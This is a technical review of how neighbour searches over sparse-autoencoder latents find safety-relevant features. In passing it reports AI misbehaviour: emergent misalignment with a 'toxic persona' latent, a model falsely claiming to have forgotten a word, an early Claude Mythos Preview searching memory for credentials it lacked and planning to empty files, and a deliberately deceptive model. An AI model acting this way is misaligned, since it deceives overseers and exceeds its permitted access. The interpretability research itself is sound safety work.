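None of these teams reports a search for secrecy, so the table is based on how each tool works.

| Tool | What it would return | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | Latents with labels about secrets, from many models and layers | Relevant latents with vague or wrong labels |
| Search by typed text | Latents active on a message such as "don't tell anyone" | Latents for kinds of secrecy that the message doesn't contain |
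| Ranked neighbour list | Latents with directions close to a known secrecy latent, whatever their labels | Related latents in distant directions or other dictionaries |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | Latents with labels close to "secrecy", and the overlaps between their neighbourhoods | Close neighbours whose labels miss the cut-off |
| Concept Explorer | A region of similar labels, once the user finds the right landmark | Decoder similarities, and latents under unexpected landmarks |
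| ConceptViz | The layers with the most labels about secrecy, then individual latents to test | Decoder similarities, and good latents in layers with few matches |

Label search and the neighbour list tend to miss different latents. A latent for spies' cover stories might have a label about false identities, so a label search for "secrecy" could miss it, while the neighbour list of a secrecy latent might include it. A latent for confidentiality clauses in contracts would probably have a label that fits the search, but its direction could be closer to other legal latents, so the same neighbour list might leave it out. It therefore makes sense to find starting latents with a label search and then look through the neighbour list of each one.

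### Do maps help people search?

No published study seems to have timed or scored people looking for latents with and without a map. Yan and colleagues and Marcílio-Jr and Eler present only their own examples, and the HUMAP paper leaves user experiments to future work.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students, three of whom had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. They then rated the tool's six parts on a five-point scale. The map scored 4.50, and the others scored between 4.42 and 4.58. One student complained that the map did not always separate relevant latents from irrelevant ones. All the students used the whole tool, so the ratings cannot show whether they would have done as well without the map.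 The paper also doesn't report how long they took or whether they chose the right latent.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) tests a tool that lists the 6,144 latents of a news classifier in a table instead of on a map. Users can sort the table by how often the classifier makes a particular prediction or mistake when a latent is active. Five PhD students explored the tool for 30 minutes and gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". One wanted to find groups of related latents, and three wanted to search for latents by token. Adding a neighbour list and a text search to the table might meet these requests as well as a map would.

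The "negative emotions" task could be used for a proper comparison. Half the participants would use the map, and the other half would have only text search and neighbour lists. The researchers would record how long each person took and score the chosen latents on texts that nobody had seen during the search.

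## Do the neighbours change with the dictionary or the distance measure?

A ranked list of neighbours avoids the errors of a flat map because its similarities are exact, but they are exact only for one dictionary and one distance measure. A second training run on the same activations, or a switch from decoder to encoder directions, could give the same starting latent different neighbours.

### The same data with a different random seed

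The random seed sets an autoencoder's starting weights. To measure how much this choice matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers first paired each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for decoder directions and once for encoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30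 per cent.

Extra runs recovered the missing latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent for adverbs such as "often" was paired with one at a similarity of 0.97. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents across runs, and longer training increased that fraction. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK dictionaries.

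If a latent's neighbours are typical of the first pair of dictionaries, about four in ten will have a counterpart in the second run, and those counterparts may not be neighbours there. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two latents with identical directions could have counterparts 46 degrees away on opposite sides, roughly at a right angle to each other. This is the worst case, and many matches are much closer. Paulo and Belrose matched individual latents and did not compare neighbour lists. One way to compare them would be to find the ten nearest neighbours of each shared latent in both runs, translate one list into the other dictionary using the matched pairs, and count the overlap.

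*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents which do not recur individually still span subspaces that do. Two runs may therefore divide the same region into different latents, so that the neighbours differ but span a similar subspace. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three seeds for Pythia 70M and finds that the crowding around a latent is a better predictor of whether it recurs than any of five other statistics. The average of 42 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to recurrence in a dense neighbourhood.

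Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same random seed for every Gemma Scope dictionary. If a latent has similar neighbours in two adjacent layers, the dictionaries' shared starting weights may be part of the reason.

### When a latent splits, merges or is missing

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they contributed something new. Those above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined dictionary then added nearly the same vector to the reconstruction twice.

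By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. A search of the smaller dictionary from this direction would still return ten neighbours, but none of them would be about "make sure".

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more misleading example. They trained dictionaries on vectors that an OpenAI model produced from astronomy abstracts. Their largest dictionary had latents for Lyman Break Galaxies (LBGs) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models of the universe. In the smaller dictionaries, the nearest latent to both was for Luminous Blue Variables (LBVs), a type of star. The three subjects have little in common except similar abbreviations, and the similarities between the latents were low.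 A reader who saw only the ranking could mistake this for feature splitting.

When a latent splits in a larger dictionary, the resulting latents can fill the neighbour list. Anthropic's largest dictionary has eleven San Francisco latents, so a list of ten neighbours for one of them could consist entirely of the other ten. In a smaller dictionary with fewer San Francisco latents, the list would have to include latents for other concepts. A fixed number of neighbours therefore covers a narrower range of meaning as the dictionary grows. A fixed similarity cut-off avoids this, but the list can be very long or empty.

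Latents can also merge. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that were close to several latents in a smaller one, and they illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six directions at right angles. A small dictionary could have one latent for each direction, and none would have a close neighbour. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each object needs one latent instead of two. "Blue square" would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the other two blue shapes and the other two squares, and 0 to the remaining four latents. The larger dictionary would therefore have neighbourhoods even though the model's directions are the same.

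To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. This second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

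If the parts are at right angles, the similarity of two latents is the sum of the products of their shared parts. An Einstein latent could therefore be close to one latent because both concern physics and to another because both concern words that begin with E, and the similarity alone does not distinguish these cases. The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, but GPT-4o mini used their descriptions to pick the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

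Following neighbours from one dictionary to the next can also give inconsistent results. O'Neill and colleagues matched latents between their smallest and largest dictionaries both directly and through a middle-sized one. If latents split cleanly, both methods should give the same matches. They did for latents that recurred almost unchanged, but for most others the two sets of matches overlapped by only 0 to 60 per cent.

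### Do neighbourhoods disappear in large enough dictionaries?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account of dictionary size. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few directions in a fixed stock. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of this stock, starting with the most common directions. The number of latents that can be active at once must also suit the data.

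Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, about 70 per cent had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents, compared with a median of 1 per cent for directions found by PCA. These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to, because common latents were the most likely to persist and a small dictionary contains mostly common ones. Peng and colleagues also compared only decoder directions for this result, without requiring the encoders to match. The narrow latents that fill a neighbourhood in a large dictionary may still be the least reproducible.

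Peng and colleagues suggest that the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge each combine their own direction with one for the region they share. If so, in a dictionary with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, the shared direction should get its own latent, and the others should move apart on the map.

This happened with latents for the first letters of a text. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" was roughly 0.85 of a direction specific to "ab" plus 0.36 of a general direction for "a", and the latent for "ap" included 0.34 of the same general direction. If the separate directions are at right angles, the shared part adds 0.36 × 0.34, or 0.12, to the similarity of the two latents. Among 22 latents for such prefixes, the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Latents for "ap" and "ad" would no longer be neighbours,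 although their meanings are as closely related as before.

The larger dictionary also allowed 128 active latents per text instead of 64, so its size may not be the cause. In a related test, a latent for "a" seemed to disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones. This pattern went away when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. Nobody has tested the prediction about San Francisco, and embedding models may differ from the middle layers of a chat model.

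### Nested dictionaries

Some newer training methods try to separate broad and narrow latents directly. A nested dictionary, also known as a Matryoshka dictionary, has its latents in a fixed order. Training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation alone, then a longer series, and so on up to the full dictionary:

L = Σⱼ βⱼ Eⱼ

where Eⱼ is the reconstruction error using only the first mⱼ latents and βⱼ is the weight of that level. As *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains, this pushes the early latents to cover broad factors and leaves the details to later ones.

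The method is a response to feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. Suppose a model has directions for "animal", "dog" and "cat", all at right angles, and represents a dog as "animal" plus "dog". An ordinary dictionary can use a single latent for the sum, so its "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs. If it does the same for cats, the dog and cat latents each have a similarity of 0.71 to the animal latent and 0.5 to each other. If the dictionary instead has a separate latent for each of the three directions, all these similarities are 0.

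*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds this contrast in artificial data with known directions. In the ordinary dictionary, broad latents were very similar to the narrower ones beneath them, while the nested dictionary recovered the true directions with little overlap. *HiPACE* (2026) argues mathematically that the first latent should take the broad direction and later ones the remainders, but the argument needs an extra assumption about the data or the training. Nested training may therefore make individual latents cleaner while removing some of the similarity that neighbour searches rely on. Joint activity would still connect the latents, because the animal latent would fire whenever the dog latent did.

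The angle between a broad latent and a narrow one may not be well defined. Peng and colleagues point out that if the narrow latent only ever fires together with the broad one, different pairs of directions give the same reconstruction. Suppose the animal latent's decoder vector is (1, 0, 0) and the dog latent's is (0, 1, 0), so that they sum to (1, 1, 0) on a dog text where both activities are 1. The sum would be the same if the dog latent's vector were (−0.5, 1, 0) and the animal latent's activity rose to 1.5 on dog texts. Both latents would fire on the same texts as before, but their cosine similarity would be −0.45 instead of 0. TopK training doesn't favour either version, because it limits only how many latents are active.

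### Four measures of closeness

With the dictionary held fixed, the choice of distance measure can still change the list.

| Measure | Two latents are close if | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | They write similar vectors | The latents share a word but not a meaning |
| Encoder directions | Similar activations make them fire | Rare latents share a direction because of how training works |
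| Activity over data | They fire on the same tokens or texts | Two pieces of one concept never fire together |
| Label embeddings | Their descriptions have similar meanings | One direction has two unrelated labels |

### Why the encoders of close latents tilt apart

Bricken and colleagues found that the encoders of similar latents point further apart than their decoders, which reduces false readings. Suppose two latents in two dimensions have decoder directions 37 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the encoders matched the decoders, each latent's reading for the other's direction would be 80 per cent of its reading for its own. Tilting each encoder outward by 13 degrees lowers this to about 66 per cent and leaves the encoders 63 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.46.

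To remove the false reading completely, each encoder would have to be at a right angle to the other latent's decoder. The two encoders would then have a similarity of −0.8, and a map of encoder directions would put the most closely related latents far apart. This does not happen for at least the real base64 latents, whose encoders are still similar.

The same geometry suggests that latents with close neighbours should have less similar encoders and decoders. If two latents' decoders have a similarity of c, removing all interference between them leaves each encoder with a similarity of √(1 − c²) to its own decoder, which is 0.99 when c is 0.1 but 0.6 when c is 0.8. O'Neill and colleagues found this pattern in a dictionary for computer science abstracts, but the correlation was slight. The average similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder was 0.57, close to the median of 0.5 in Neel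 Nanda's replication, even though the two directions were parallel when training started. Each encoder also has to filter out interference from thousands of more distant latents, which may be why the nearest neighbour predicts so little.

Nanda's very rare latents share an encoder direction but not a decoder direction, so an encoder map can be badly misleading. The shared direction also appeared when Nanda trained with another seed, which might suggest that it is meaningful.

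Anthropic's researchers later proposed a simpler explanation. The rare latents had probably never learned a useful decoder direction, so training reduced how often they fired. It shrank their weights on most neurons and left weights on a few neurons that are only weakly active throughout the data. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector from each activation before encoding it, so these neurons provide a nearly constant input. Weights of the opposite sign turn that input into a negative offset that keeps the latent from firing. All the latents suppressed this way end up with similar encoders. A direction that recurs across seeds can therefore come from the training method and have no meaning in the language model.

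Measuring the similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder can help identify such cases before mapping. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that these similarities fall into two well-separated groups, and excludes latents with a similarity of 0.1 or less. But the right threshold may differ between dictionaries.

### Activity and labels

Decoder similarity takes much less computation than joint activity, so Leask and colleagues checked whether it could be used instead. They compared latents from their dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, the two measures agreed closely, with an R² of 0.87. But each pair came from two different dictionaries, where a high similarity often means that both have learned the same latent, so the result does not show that neighbours within one dictionary fire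 together.

The families of latents that O'Neill and colleagues found suggest that joint activity and decoder distance often give a latent different neighbours. They grouped latents by how often they were active on the same abstracts, and arranged each group with a broad parent above narrower children. In one astronomy dictionary, a parent and child were active together about twelve times as often as two children. Two children of the same parent may therefore be far apart by joint activity, even if their decoder vectors are similar. The researchers also looked for large blocks or clusters in the decoder matrix itself and found none.

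Label embeddings are vectors that represent the meaning of each latent's description, so the distances between them depend on the labeller as well as the latent. O'Neill and colleagues compared dictionaries trained separately on astronomy and computer science abstracts. They found ten pairs of latents with almost identical directions and clear labels that shared little meaning. One pair was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The latents in these pairs also had similar activity, with an average similarity score of 0.91. Perhaps each pair detects one general property, such as parts within a larger structure, and the labels differ because the labelling model was shown only astronomy papers for one latent and only computer science papers for the other. A map built from label embeddings would place the two latents in each pair far apart.

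Yan and colleagues set out to examine how well similar directions correspond to similar meanings, but they present individual cases rather than an overall correlation. They also name the quality of automatic labels as a key limitation. Finding the same neighbours by direction and by label is useful evidence, because the labelling model never sees the decoder direction. If the two lists differ, either one could be wrong.

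### Hubs and the mean direction

If each latent's neighbour list has ten entries, the average latent appears in exactly ten lists, but a few may appear in hundreds. These latents are called hubs, and they are common in high-dimensional data. A hub can displace more informative neighbours from many lists.

One cause is a direction that most latents share. Let wᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average of these directions over all latents. The average similarity of latent i to the whole dictionary is wᵢ · μ. A latent that points along μ is fairly similar to almost every other latent, whatever it represents. Subtracting μ from every direction removes this effect.

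For example, five latents could have the decoder vectors A = (6, 3, 2), B = (6, 3, −2), C = (6, −3, 2), D = (6, −3, −2) and H = (7, 0, 0), each of length 7. Their mean is (6.2, 0, 0). The table gives their cosine similarities to A before and after subtracting the mean from all five vectors.

| Latent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| D | 0.47 | −0.99 |

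Before the subtraction, H is the nearest neighbour of all four other latents. Afterwards, H is almost at a right angle to each of them. A and B are now nearest neighbours, as are C and D. The subtraction also makes A and D look like opposites, although their original directions were fairly similar.

The average similarity over all pairs is about ‖μ‖², so it shows whether subtracting μ matters. In Kendiukhov's dictionary for the cell model Geneformer, this average was 0.0007, so μ has a length of about 0.03 and subtracting it would change little. If the average were 0.1, μ would have a length of about 0.32, and the neighbour lists could change a lot.

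Subtracting the mean can also remove real structure. If a third of a dictionary's latents respond to computer code, μ will lean towards code, and subtracting it will make the code latents look less alike. Dead latents also affect μ unless the mapmaker removes them first. Some hubs are meaningful. In the feature absorption example, the animal latent is closer to the dog latent than the cat latent is, so it could come first in the neighbour lists of latents for dozens of specific animals. It is therefore worth reading a hub's activating texts before discarding it, and comparing the neighbour lists with and without subtracting the mean.

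### Opposite directions

Latents with opposite directions can be closely related, like those for white and black shirts in the image model DINOv2. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds many opposite pairs among latents that fire often in GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries. It detects them by multiplying the encoder similarity of two latents by their decoder similarity. If both are −0.95, the product is 0.90. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner with which the product was above 0.9.

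These pairs arise because a latent's activity cannot be negative. If a model represents a quantity along a line, with positive values in one direction and negative values in the other, the autoencoder needs one latent for each side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that the best autoencoder for a single number needs only one latent if the number is usually zero, and two with opposite directions if it usually isn't. The opposite pairs in Gemma 2 disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activity, which supports this account.

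Ranking neighbours by absolute cosine similarity would bring latents with opposite decoder vectors to the top of the list. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses absolute values to match latents across seeds. A neighbourhood map should show the sign, because a latent that adds a vector has the opposite effect of one that subtracts it.

Opposite directions do not always represent opposite ideas. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies latents whose activity can be positive or negative, examining the 64 most strongly active latents at each of three places in two language models. In three of these six sets, at most one latent made real use of both signs. In another set, a latent that used both signs was positive on a sentence about an education campaign and negative on standard text from Murdoch-owned media and product pitches. The paper warns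 against treating such examples as evidence that the two signs generally have opposite meanings.

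## How is a neighbourhood searched for safety-relevant latents?

A neighbour search starts from a latent already considered relevant, so researchers need another way to find that first latent. The search returns only candidates, which researchers then need to test, because a similar decoder direction doesn't show that a latent matters for safety. Templeton and colleagues describe the ranking step but not a full procedure. The procedure below adds tests like those in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of latents that control harmful behaviour in GPT-4o.

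### The search, step by step

1. Choose one or more starting latents whose effect on the model is already known, and put them in a set S.
2. Score every other live latent by its cosine similarity to the latents in S, and sort the dictionary by this score.
3. Take the 50 highest-scoring latents that nobody has examined yet. Read each one's automatic label and some texts that activate it, weakly as well as strongly.
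4. Run the model on fresh prompts, half of which bring out the behaviour of interest while the other half are similar but harmless. Note which candidates are more active on the first half.
5. Steer the model with each candidate in both directions, and grade the answers without knowing which latent produced them.
6. Add the candidates that pass to S and return to step 2.
7. Stop when a round produces no more successes than randomly chosen latents would.

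The stopping rule requires a control group. Suppose 2 per cent of several hundred random latents pass steps 3 to 5. In a round of 50 irrelevant candidates, one would then pass on average, and three or more would pass about 8 per cent of the time. Stopping when fewer than three candidates pass would therefore seldom prolong a search that had run out of relevant latents, but it could end a search too early if the remaining ones lie further down the list.

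### Testing the candidates

Labels help decide what to read first, but rejecting candidates by label alone is risky. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a latent that is most active on long political arguments. Someone looking for malice would probably have skipped it, but it steered an OpenAI model towards misaligned answers more strongly than any other latent tested. Another team compared 90 autoencoders and found only a weak positive link between how interpretable an autoencoder's latents were and how useful they were for steering.

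To steer with latent i, Templeton and colleagues replace its activity fᵢ(x) with a chosen value a and leave the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

x′ = x + (a − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ

They usually had to set the activation a outside the latent's normal range to get interesting results, typically between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They suspect such large values are necessary because related latents are normally active together, and the experiments changed only one at a time. If so, steering a candidate might work only when its neighbours are steered too.

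Steering strength needs an upper limit, because a model damaged by strong steering can give bad answers for reasons unrelated to the latent. In a separate study, Anthropic varied a steering factor from −20 to 20 and found that the model's abilities dropped significantly outside the range −5 to 5. Wang and colleagues set the strength separately for each latent, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. They looked for latents whose decoder direction made the original GPT-4o more misaligned when added and made misaligned versions less misaligned when subtracted.

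Strong steering can also suppress the behaviour that a latent represents. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an early version of the model that had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked. When the researchers amplified a latent for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it refused to continue. It also searched less when they steered in the opposite direction, but then it pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Step 5 should therefore use several steering strengths and count refusals separately.

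### Closest starting latent or average?

When there are several starting latents, such as one for secrecy and one for betrayal, step 2 can score a candidate by its similarity to the closest one or by its average similarity to all of them.

| Candidate | Similarity to secrecy | Similarity to betrayal | Closest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a diagnosis private | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
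| Conspiring against a friend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidential documents | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The conspiracy latent ranks last by the closest-latent score but first by the average. Averaging favours candidates that share something with every starting latent, which helps when the starting latents are variants of one concept. If three starting latents each consist of 0.8 of a common direction and 0.6 of a direction of their own, and all four directions are at right angles, each latent has a similarity of 0.8 to the common direction. Their average has a similarity of 0.92, because averaging shrinks the individual parts relative to the common one.

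Averaging similarity across the starting latents works badly when they have little in common. If ten starting latents are at right angles to one another, an exact copy of one would have an average similarity of only 0.1. A latent with a similarity of 0.15 to all ten would rank above it, but might be a hub that is fairly similar to much of the dictionary.

The closest-latent score would find the copy, but it has two problems. If one starting latent has many similar latents, they can fill the top of the list. Taking the same number of candidates from each starting latent's list prevents this. The search can also drift away from the original starting latents as S grows. After three steps, each between latents with a similarity of 0.8, the last latent's similarity to the first could be as low as −0.35. It helps to record which latent led to each candidate and how similar the candidate is to the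 original starting latents.

The two scores also need different cut-offs, because averaging over four starting latents at right angles to each other halves the score's standard deviation for random directions, from 0.016 to 0.008 in 4,096 dimensions.

### The cost of a query

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents. Assuming that each decoder direction has 4,096 numbers, comparing one starting latent with the whole dictionary takes

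33,554,432 × 4,096 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹

multiplications, if all the directions already have length 1. The cost is proportional to the true width. Leaving out the dead latents reduces the figure to about 4.8 × 10¹⁰. At two bytes per number, the decoder matrix takes up about 275 gigabytes, or 96 without the dead latents, so reading it from memory may take longer than the arithmetic.

Each query takes about as much compute as processing two tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. The closest-latent score requires one query for each starting latent, while the average requires only one in total, because averaging the similarities gives the same result as averaging the starting directions and comparing each candidate with that average.

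Testing 50 candidates by steering on 44 prompts, at one strength and with 200-token answers, means generating 440,000 tokens. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about 220,000 times as much compute as the query. A person would also need more than four hours to read the labels and texts of 50 candidates, at five minutes each. The number of candidates worth testing therefore limits a search much more than the size of the dictionary does.

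### Four ways to find a latent

Looking at neighbours is one of four methods that Templeton and colleagues used to find particular latents. They relied mainly on targeted prompts, either one at a time or in sets.

| Method | How it selects latents | Safety-relevant example |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | High activity on a chosen token | Inner conflict |
| Sets of prompts | Active on all the positive prompts and none of the negative ones | Threatening or self-aware AI |
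| Geometry | Decoder direction close to that of a known latent | None identified |
| Attribution | Large estimated effect on the next token | A general latent for harmful content |

A single prompt often activates latents for punctuation or particular words, but using a set of prompts can filter these out. The researchers asked Claude to write some of the prompts, such as ones about AIs pretending to be good. To find latents related to the model's idea of itself, they asked it questions such as "How do you feel?" and removed latents that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for self-aware AI, ghosts and entrapment. For unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones based on which latents were active.

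Attribution estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's choice between two possible next tokens. If g is the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores with respect to the activation, the attribution of latent i is

fᵢ(x) (g · wᵢ)

Attribution scores a latent highly only if the latent is active and its decoder direction favours the chosen token. It can find latents that are not strongly active. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, but ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, attribution identified a general latent for harmful content as the strongest contributor to the word "cannot" in the model's refusal.

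The other three methods find only latents that are active on the researchers' prompts. A neighbour search can also find latents that none of those prompts activated, so it is a useful second step after researchers have found a starting latent through a prompt or attribution.

Templeton and colleagues say they found "some interesting features" with the geometric method and refer readers to the neighbourhoods on their maps. They don't link the method to any particular safety-relevant latent. An appendix lists 90 latents that might matter for safety, with a short description of each but no account of how the researchers found it. Several are close in meaning, including two about modifying viruses to make them spread more easily. A neighbour search could produce such pairs, but so could a set of prompts about engineered viruses.

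Other parts of the paper suggest that the researchers relied heavily on prompts to find these latents. In one experiment, they compared seven latents, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI, with directions calculated from a few example texts. In most cases, these were the same texts they had originally used to find the latent. The list of contributions credits Adam Pearce and Hoagy Cunningham with developing the neighbour search and eight other people with finding the safety-relevant latents, though those eight may have used the search.

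### The forgotten word

A prompt can supply the starting point for a search, as it did with the inner conflict latent. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model replied that it had, although models of this type cannot erase part of a conversation on request. The researchers then looked at the latents active just before the model's final answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas.

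They repeated the conversation with this latent held at twice its maximum activity before the final answer. The model then revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Activating another latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

This is one conversation, and the researchers do not report how many other latents they tried or what happened when they activated an unrelated latent equally strongly. Perhaps many disturbances of that size would interrupt the model's tendency to go along with requests. Even so, the case shows why prompts are useful for finding starting latents. Searching the labels for "deception" would probably have missed this latent, which is labelled as being about dilemmas, and the researchers write that they might not have predicted that it would be active.

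No one had yet searched this latent's neighbours, but its neighbourhood map suggests which ones to try next. The neighbouring latent for logical inconsistencies might respond to the contradiction between the model's claim and the word still present in the conversation. The one for conflicting allegiances might matter more when a company's instructions conflict with a user's interests. The one for relationship breakups seems less promising.

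A new test could ask the model to forget a phone number and, in a matched conversation, ask it only to leave the number out of its answer, which it can do. If one of the neighbourhood's guilt latents was active before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten the number, but not in the matched conversation, that latent would be worth steering. Templeton and colleagues report no tests of the neighbours, but a later model provides some evidence that guilt latents can matter. While monitoring Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found one active when the model lacked a tool for deleting files and planned to empty them instead. The researchers did not find this case through a neighbour search.

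The decoder similarity between the inner conflict and honesty latents would also be useful to know. Anthropic could calculate it directly because both latents come from the smallest dictionary. If it is low, a search starting from one could miss the other, even though both made the model tell the truth.

### Later uses of decoder similarity

Most later searches for safety-relevant latents have relied on activity or attribution and used decoder similarity only as a check, if at all. Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They started with 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o and kept the 1,000 whose average activity on 44 prompts rose most after such training. They then used steering to narrow these to ten. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, most active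 on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others concerned sarcasm.

The researchers compared decoder directions only afterwards, to check whether the ten latents simply represented the same concept. The latents were much more similar to one another than random latents were, but far from identical, and the four most similar all concerned sarcasm. A search starting from one sarcasm latent might therefore have found the other sarcasm latents, but latents that are more similar than random ones don't necessarily rank high on a neighbour list. In a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, one in the top 0.1 per cent can still have about 2,000 ranked ahead of it. The researchers could check whether such a search would work by reporting where each of the ten ranks among the neighbours of the other nine.

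Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected latents by attribution instead of by change in activity, because the latents that change most during training need not cause the bad behaviour. They took 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, one good and one bad for each prompt, and selected the 100 latents that contributed most to the bad answers relative to the good ones. This set contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 chosen by change in activity did. The researchers calculated the attributions by projecting activations onto decoder directions, but did not use one latent's direction to find another. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 research updates that a latent's connections to later parts of the model also predict whether it will steer behaviour.

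Anthropic's model reports describe similar methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrasting sets of prompts to find latents for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, then monitored them during training. According to Anthropic's interpretability team, the report on Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on contrasting prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the model's internal representations at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the comparison showed latents related to evaluations becoming active more often, and that the researchers then steered with them. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a follow-up to an Anthropic auditing study, compares latent activity in two kinds of answer from a deliberately deceptive model.

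Two studies from 2026 used decoder similarity to interpret latents they had already found. Anthropic compared the risky-code latent in Claude Mythos Preview with emotion vectors calculated from stories about characters who feel those emotions. The ten closest vectors were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" with a similarity of 0.13. Anthropic considers this consistent with its idea that the latent has a negative connotation, which could explain why amplifying it led to refusals. The agreement among the ten is more informative than the low similarity, but vectors for similar emotions probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are not independent evidence.

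The other study, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), examines a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. It uses a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for a model before and after extra training. The latent most responsible for the misalignment also had the highest similarity in the dictionary to vectors for a toxic persona (0.171) and a refusing persona (0.175), so a search starting from either vector would have ranked it first. Both values are about ten standard deviations above chance in the model's 3,584 dimensions, but they don't distinguish toxicity from refusal.

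*Delta-Crosscoder* attributes the low values to a single latent combining several kinds of misbehaviour, since some latents in earlier work had reached similarities of nearly 0.4. This may be part of the reason, but a latent that combined four persona directions equally, with the directions at right angles to each other, would still have a similarity of 0.5 to each. It would have to combine more than 30 such directions for the similarity to fall to 0.17.

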